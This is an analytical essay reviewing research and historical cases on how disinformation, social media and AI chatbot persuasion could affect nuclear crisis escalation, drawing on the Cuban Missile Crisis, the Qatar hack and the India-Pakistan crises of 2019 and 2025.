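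The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, which helps anyone who wants to spread disinformation.

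These results are hard to reconcile with O'Loughlin's view that opinion is very difficult to change, at least in the short run. But when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist can run many chatbots at once, but still has to find people willing to talk to them.

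The effect also depends on the topic. According to Smithsonian Magazine, chatbots shifted Americans' ratings of presidential candidates by only a few points, but shifted Canadian and Polish voters by about ten. On the legalisation of psychedelics, the shift among Americans was roughly 10 to 14 points. This fits O'Loughlin's argument about identity, since a presidential candidate stands for a party and a way of life, and most people have no such loyalty on psychedelics. Kalla, whose review O'Loughlin relied on, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

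Tailoring messages to individuals, a concern in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, seems to add little persuasive power. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised AI messages nor conversations with an AI were much more persuasive than one generic message.

The fading of these effects is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear crisis may last days, and an opinion that fades over several months could still put pressure on a government during one. Reaching enough people that quickly would be difficult unless they were already turning to a chatbot for news. In that case, the company that runs the chatbot, or anyone who had tampered with it, would have more influence than a foreign government with a network of fake accounts. None of these experiments involved national leaders or a military emergency.

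### Regulating the platforms

Trinkunas and colleagues propose that governments regulate the platforms' business models instead of what people say on them. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they have reason to show users whatever holds their attention, accurate or not. In the United States, the First Amendment rules out most regulation of content, but governments could still require platforms to show where a post or advertisement comes from, so that users can judge its reliability. The editors expect companies to resist, although uniform rules might relieve them of some liability. The editors leave open how a platform could stay profitable while spreading less false information.

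Business models and speech are harder to separate than this proposal assumes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression that the First Amendment can protect. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Requiring people to identify themselves would also expose dissidents and whistleblowers with good reason to stay anonymous.

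The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public security, offer a feed not based on profiling, and keep a public archive of advertisements. With such an archive, a journalist could have found the advertisements aimed at Corbyn. Separate rules, in force since October 2025, require political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

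Social media platforms have both weakened and strengthened their safeguards against manipulation. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023, which made studies like Starbird's much harder. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. In November 2025 X began to show the country where an account is based. A month later the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as proof of a genuine account.

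The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI. This disclosure alone may not protect them much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot. A label identifying it as an AI made little difference to its persuasiveness. Telling participants that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated two points or more. A hostile state will not volunteer that information, so a platform would have to work out who is behind an account and what they want.

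## How false information could escalate a nuclear crisis

Hasty judgement and hostile messages endanger crisis stability only if they push governments towards nuclear use, which is the last step in the book's argument. Deterrence depends on some risk of escalation. In *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) point out that if no crisis could end in nuclear use, nuclear weapons would have no deterrent value, and an aggressive state could start a conventional war without fearing them. False information is a concern because it adds risk that no government chose or can control.

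### Mistakes about weapons and plans

In a crisis, each side has to judge what the other can do. If a government reads a false report that hackers have cut the link to its missile submarines, it may fire its other weapons while it still can. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr expect states to attempt such deception, for example by sending messages meant to make the people who run an enemy's forces doubt their own systems. A state could also exaggerate its own ability to retaliate, though that might prevent an attack.

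Leaders also add to the confusion. On 3 March 2026, during the American-Israeli war against Iran, Trump posted that American munitions stocks were "virtually unlimited", according to Nottingham Trent University's *When diplomacy becomes a digital spectacle* (2026). Foreign intelligence services then had to decide how much of this was boasting.

Better data reveals less about an enemy's intentions than about its weapons. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether its owner plans to fire first. Misjudging intentions in either direction is dangerous, because concessions can encourage an expansionist state and threats can provoke a frightened one. Even a true statement can mislead. During the North Korea crisis, Trump planned to tweet that the families of American troops were leaving South Korea, which Pyongyang would probably have read as a sign of imminent attack.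 His advisers talked him out of it. In their 2023 book on information campaigns, the strategy and nuclear policy specialists Freedman and Williams call this the most dangerous moment of the crisis.

A third party could also provoke two nuclear powers into fighting by spreading a false story. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr imagine an unverified report of a nuclear explosion in disputed territory. Satellites and seismometers could soon show that the story was false, at least for governments that have them. It would take longer to disprove a report that the enemy was preparing to strike, and the enemy's denial might not help. Governments can reach each other far faster than in 1962, but other governments may not believe one that routinely lies, even in an emergency.

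### Public anger and tied hands

Greenhill's chapter is about political pressure. She groups rumours, conspiracy theories, myths, propaganda and fake news under the term "extra-factual information". In Tufts Now's *Faking the News*, she said political actors use it to "scare, persuade, mobilize and distract". According to the Belfer Center's summary of her work, verified facts are often hardest to get in wars and other emergencies, when people need them most.

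She is interested in political escalation, which includes harsher rhetoric, wider war aims and looser rules of engagement. For example, a false report of an atrocity might lead a president to promise revenge. The promise makes restraint politically damaging at home and alarms the enemy's public, who press their own government to respond. According to Jablanski and colleagues' summary, she concludes that such stories are dangerous because they can create resolve that did not exist before and limit leaders' options.

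The political risk of backing down can also prevent a war. A threat is more credible if the leader who made it would lose office for abandoning it, so the other side may give way. The danger is greatest when both leaders would lose office by backing down. *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, a dissertation on provocation, treats harsh rhetoric and low-level violence as a cause of unwanted escalation distinct from accidents and misread signals.

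A crisis may make people more likely to believe rumours. Greenhill's study of conflict zones, *Rumor Has It*, found that whether people believed a rumour depended on their worldview, sense of threat and earlier exposure to rumours, but not on their education, income, age or gender. People who were more receptive to rumours were also more likely to think the conflict could not be solved, although either attitude could have come first.

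Newspapers could stir up anger long before social media. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, and some newspapers blamed Spain without proof. By late April the United States was blockading Cuba and at war with Spain. War on the Rocks cites the conflict as an early example of fake news, but historians still disagree about how much the press influenced President McKinley.

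### Leaders who believe their own propaganda

In *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb*, Lewis (2020) examines blowback, in which a state's propaganda misleads its own officials. His historical example is Yuri Andropov, who, as head of the KGB, ordered his officers to look for signs of an American surprise attack. The officers knew what he expected and sent fabricated reports that confirmed it. By the war scare of 1983, Andropov was leading the Soviet Union and, in Lewis's account, had absorbed the fear of an American attack.

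Lewis's main modern case concerns American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. In August 2016 someone at a public forum asked a former Romanian president whether the United States was moving its nuclear weapons out of Turkey. The news site Euractiv soon reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the weapons were going to Deveselu, the site in Romania. Deveselu had no aircraft to carry the bombs and nowhere to store them. The Russian outlet Sputnik still ran at least four stories about the report, which also spread through Twitter. Lewis concedes that the evidence of Russian involvement is circumstantial.

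Russian officials had long said that the United States could secretly turn such sites into bases for nuclear missiles aimed at Russia. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said in 2009 that the Russians believed this about interceptors planned for Poland. Russian negotiators later obtained a ban on conversions in the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. Putin has said that a conversion would take hours and that Russia would not be able to see it. Lewis fears that in a crisis, officials who think a conversion could have happened may come to believe that it did.

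Jablanski and colleagues overstate this case. They call the Russian claim "completely untrue" and say that Russian negotiators came to believe it, but Lewis writes that we cannot know whether Putin does. Lewis also admits that a conversion is feasible. In August 2019 the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a ground-based version of the type of launcher installed at Deveselu. There is no evidence of a secret plan, but Russian planners could worry about the launchers without believing their own propaganda. Inspections, which Lewis recommends, would help whether or not they believed it.

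Lewis finds a similar myth in Washington, where many officials believe that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons early in a losing war to frighten NATO into a settlement. Several specialists consider the evidence for this doctrine weak, but the belief helped persuade the Pentagon to put a low-yield warhead on some Trident submarine missiles. A radar operator cannot tell whether an incoming Trident carries a small warhead or a large one. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a single Trident, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Lewis says Yeltsin held back because he did not think President Bill Clinton would attack. A Russian president already at war with NATO would have less reason to believe that about an American president.

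Russia has given Western officials more reason to worry since Lewis wrote. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some commentators dismiss these threats as bluff, and a threat does not prove that Russia has the doctrine Lewis doubts. Lewis's cases make it plausible that officials can act on false beliefs about nuclear weapons, but the Andropov case shows that this could happen without social media.

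### The Cuban Missile Crisis with social media

President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and consulted his advisers in secret for six days before announcing a naval blockade. In the book's imagined version, Bellingcat's pictures come out on 12 October. Jablanski and colleagues put this four days before Kennedy told the world, but he did so on 22 October, ten days later.

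The secrecy mattered because, as Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr note, both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reacted aggressively at first and later became more cautious. The White House persuaded the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to delay the story, but it could hardly persuade millions of social media users to do the same. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and a leak might have wrecked that bargain.

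Modern satellites would also have changed the start of the crisis, because each side would have seen a large deployment sooner. The first Soviet missiles reached Cuba in September 1962. If satellites had exposed them then, Kennedy would have had less privacy but more time before they were ready to fire. Khrushchev might not have tried to hide them.

Kennedy did not fully control the news even in 1962. On 10 October Senator Kenneth Keating announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, but he published no pictures. Slow communication was also dangerous. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr describe how a Soviet submarine crew mistook American signalling charges for an attack, and how one officer's opposition kept them from firing a nuclear weapon. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, Radio Moscow broadcast his message because diplomatic channels were too slow. Fast public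 news helped Khrushchev show that he was backing down, although it could have harmed Kennedy's deliberations.

### The Pakistani tweet and the Qatar hack

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published a fabricated story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed the story and tweeted that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry replied on Twitter that the threat was fictitious, and Asif then wrote that Pakistan's weapons were only a deterrent.

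Asif had apparently not checked the story, but Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, and he had no authority to order a launch on his own. Israel's government, which he thought had made the threat, also corrected the story on the platform where he had replied.

In May 2017 hackers posted friendly remarks about Iran and Hamas on the website of Qatar's state news agency and falsely attributed them to the country's emir. Qatar denied the remarks, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and began a blockade that lasted until January 2021. American intelligence officials told the *Washington Post* that the Emirati government had arranged the hack, which it denied.

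If those officials were right, at least one government acted on a story it knew to be false. In that case, the remarks were a pretext in an old quarrel over Qatar's foreign policy, and fact-checking could not have stopped the blockade. None of these states has nuclear weapons, but a nuclear power could use a false story in the same way.

### India and Pakistan in 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. On 26 February, Indian aircraft attacked what India called a terrorist camp at Balakot, in Pakistan. Pakistan then shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it soon returned (Center for Media Engagement, *Fake News and Real Tensions*, 2019).

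False claims began almost at once. Indian media reported that bombs had killed about 300 militants at Balakot, while Pakistan said they had hit an empty hillside. Satellite images later showed the main buildings still standing. Pakistan's military spokesman said two Indian pilots had been captured, then corrected the number to one. Social media users passed off old footage as new.

Some of these claims may have calmed the crisis. Indians could believe that their air force had avenged the bombing, and Pakistanis could believe that the airstrike had missed, so both governments could stop without seeming to have lost. ISAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore, noted that Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, used televised speeches to invite India to talks and present his country as the peaceful side. If an analyst had proved on the first morning that the Balakot strike had failed, India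 might have faced more pressure to attack again.

The most dangerous false belief seems to have come through official channels. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state during the crisis, wrote in his 2023 memoir that an Indian counterpart told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief denied this and believed that India was preparing its own. Pompeo says American diplomats needed several hours to convince each side that it was wrong. He had reason to exaggerate his role, but his account is a better example of the misread intentions that Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr feared than any viral post from that week. He does not say that either government got the idea from social media.

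### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The next crisis was more violent. Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched missile and air strikes on 7 May. The two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May.

An analyst writing for BASIC, a British organisation that works on nuclear risk, found that the usual means of controlling information broke down more than in past crises. India ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, and Pakistan lifted a block on X that had lasted more than a year.

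A deepfake made from footage of an earlier press conference showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appearing to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Indian television channels also spread false reports that did not require AI. On the night of 8 May, they said that India's navy had attacked Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest.

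Officials used the same material. When CNN asked Asif, again Pakistan's defence minister, for evidence that his country had shot down five Indian jets, he said it was all over social media. India later admitted losing aircraft but not that number. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was quoting a forged front page when he told the Senate that a British newspaper had called the Pakistani air force the king of the skies.

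After India struck Pakistani air bases on 10 May, social media users claimed that it had also hit an underground nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near one of the bases, and caused a radiation leak. An Indian air marshal denied on 12 May that India had hit the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The rumour spread mainly after the ceasefire, so it cannot have caused the fighting.

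If the false report had spread earlier in the day, it might have done more harm. Angry Pakistanis might have demanded retaliation, or Indian commanders might have expected retaliation and prepared to strike first. Pakistan's commanders probably would not have been deceived, because they could check their own site. The signals that day were already confusing. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, and Asif then said no such meeting had taken place or was scheduled.

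Real attacks seem to have driven the escalation. There is no public evidence that a deepfake or rumour led either government to order a strike. American officials pressed both sides to stop, and the two armies agreed the ceasefire by telephone. Trump announced it on social media and later said the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". India insisted it had settled the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

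The reaction to the ceasefire lends some support to Greenhill's warning about tied hands. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced it, Indian nationalists abused him so fiercely that he restricted access to his X account. The abuse did not undo the ceasefire, but it showed other officials that they might be attacked for showing restraint.

### What can keep a crisis under control

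Technology can also calm a crisis, as the Stanley Foundation recognised. Open-source analysts can expose a fabricated attack, and officials can use private messages as a back channel.

Public messages can also help calm a crisis. In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Within hours, its foreign minister tweeted that Iran had concluded its response and did not seek war, and Trump tweeted "All is well!" The governments were also passing messages through Swiss diplomats, so the tweets were only part of what eased the crisis. That same night, an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Independent analysis of videos from the scene helped force Iran to admit this three days later.

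Trinkunas and colleagues name two limits on what disinformation can achieve. Great powers keep their military superiority whatever people post, and they may punish an influence operation that goes too far. A state may also hold back for fear that its falsehoods will mislead its own people. But Trinkunas and colleagues acknowledge that military superiority offers less protection against a weaker country with nuclear weapons, and that fear of misleading the public at home will not deter anyone who simply wants chaos.

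Freedman and Williams are more sceptical of the danger. They studied the India-Pakistan crisis of 2019, the American-Iranian crisis of 2020, China's messages about Covid-19 and the conflict in Ukraine from 2013 to 2023. They found that information campaigns mostly reinforced what domestic audiences already believed and rarely persuaded foreigners, and that military options, economic risks and political stakes mattered more. In *Changing the Narrative*, a post about the book, Freedman wrote that some false stories stick but that their political impact is "still slight".

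Freedman and Williams's conclusion that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis" is convincing about war, but they also describe a tweet that started a serious diplomatic dispute. In August 2018 Canada's foreign minister, writing for a Canadian audience, called for the release of two Saudi activists. Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador and recalled its students. Freedman and Williams also warn, as Greenhill does, that a campaign at home can increase the pressure on an authoritarian leader to escalate, which means that a campaign can narrow its own government's choices even if it persuades no foreigners.

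CNAS (2024), an American think tank, doubts that countries stumble into war, arguing that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This counts against the idea that a provocation or an accident will start a war by itself. It counts less against Lewis and Greenhill's arguments, because a leader can authorise a war on the basis of a false belief or under public pressure.

### Why peaceful endings do not settle the risk

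*A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) examines five crises between India and Pakistan that American mediation helped to end. None ended in nuclear use, but five cases are too few to establish that the risk is low. If each crisis had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of all five ending without it would have been 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If each had carried a 1 per cent chance, it would have been 95 per cent. Five peaceful endings are therefore unsurprising under either assumption.

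The estimate is harder still because the crises were not really independent or alike. Leaders may have learned caution from one crisis, or that they could safely go further in the next. *The Future of South Asia*, a roundtable of specialists, notes that India's strikes of 2016 and 2019 lowered the threshold for military action. American mediators may also be less willing or less trusted next time. Direct fighting between nuclear powers is rarer than crises between them. Dawn's *The India-Pakistan Doomsday Machine* counts only two major clashes on the ground, between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999.

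The effect of social media is harder to estimate than the overall risk. The fighting in 2025 was heavier than in 2019 and the deepfakes were better, but India had also chosen more targets and both sides had more drones. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know what leaders read, what they believed and which options they rejected during the crisis, and governments usually keep such records secret for decades.
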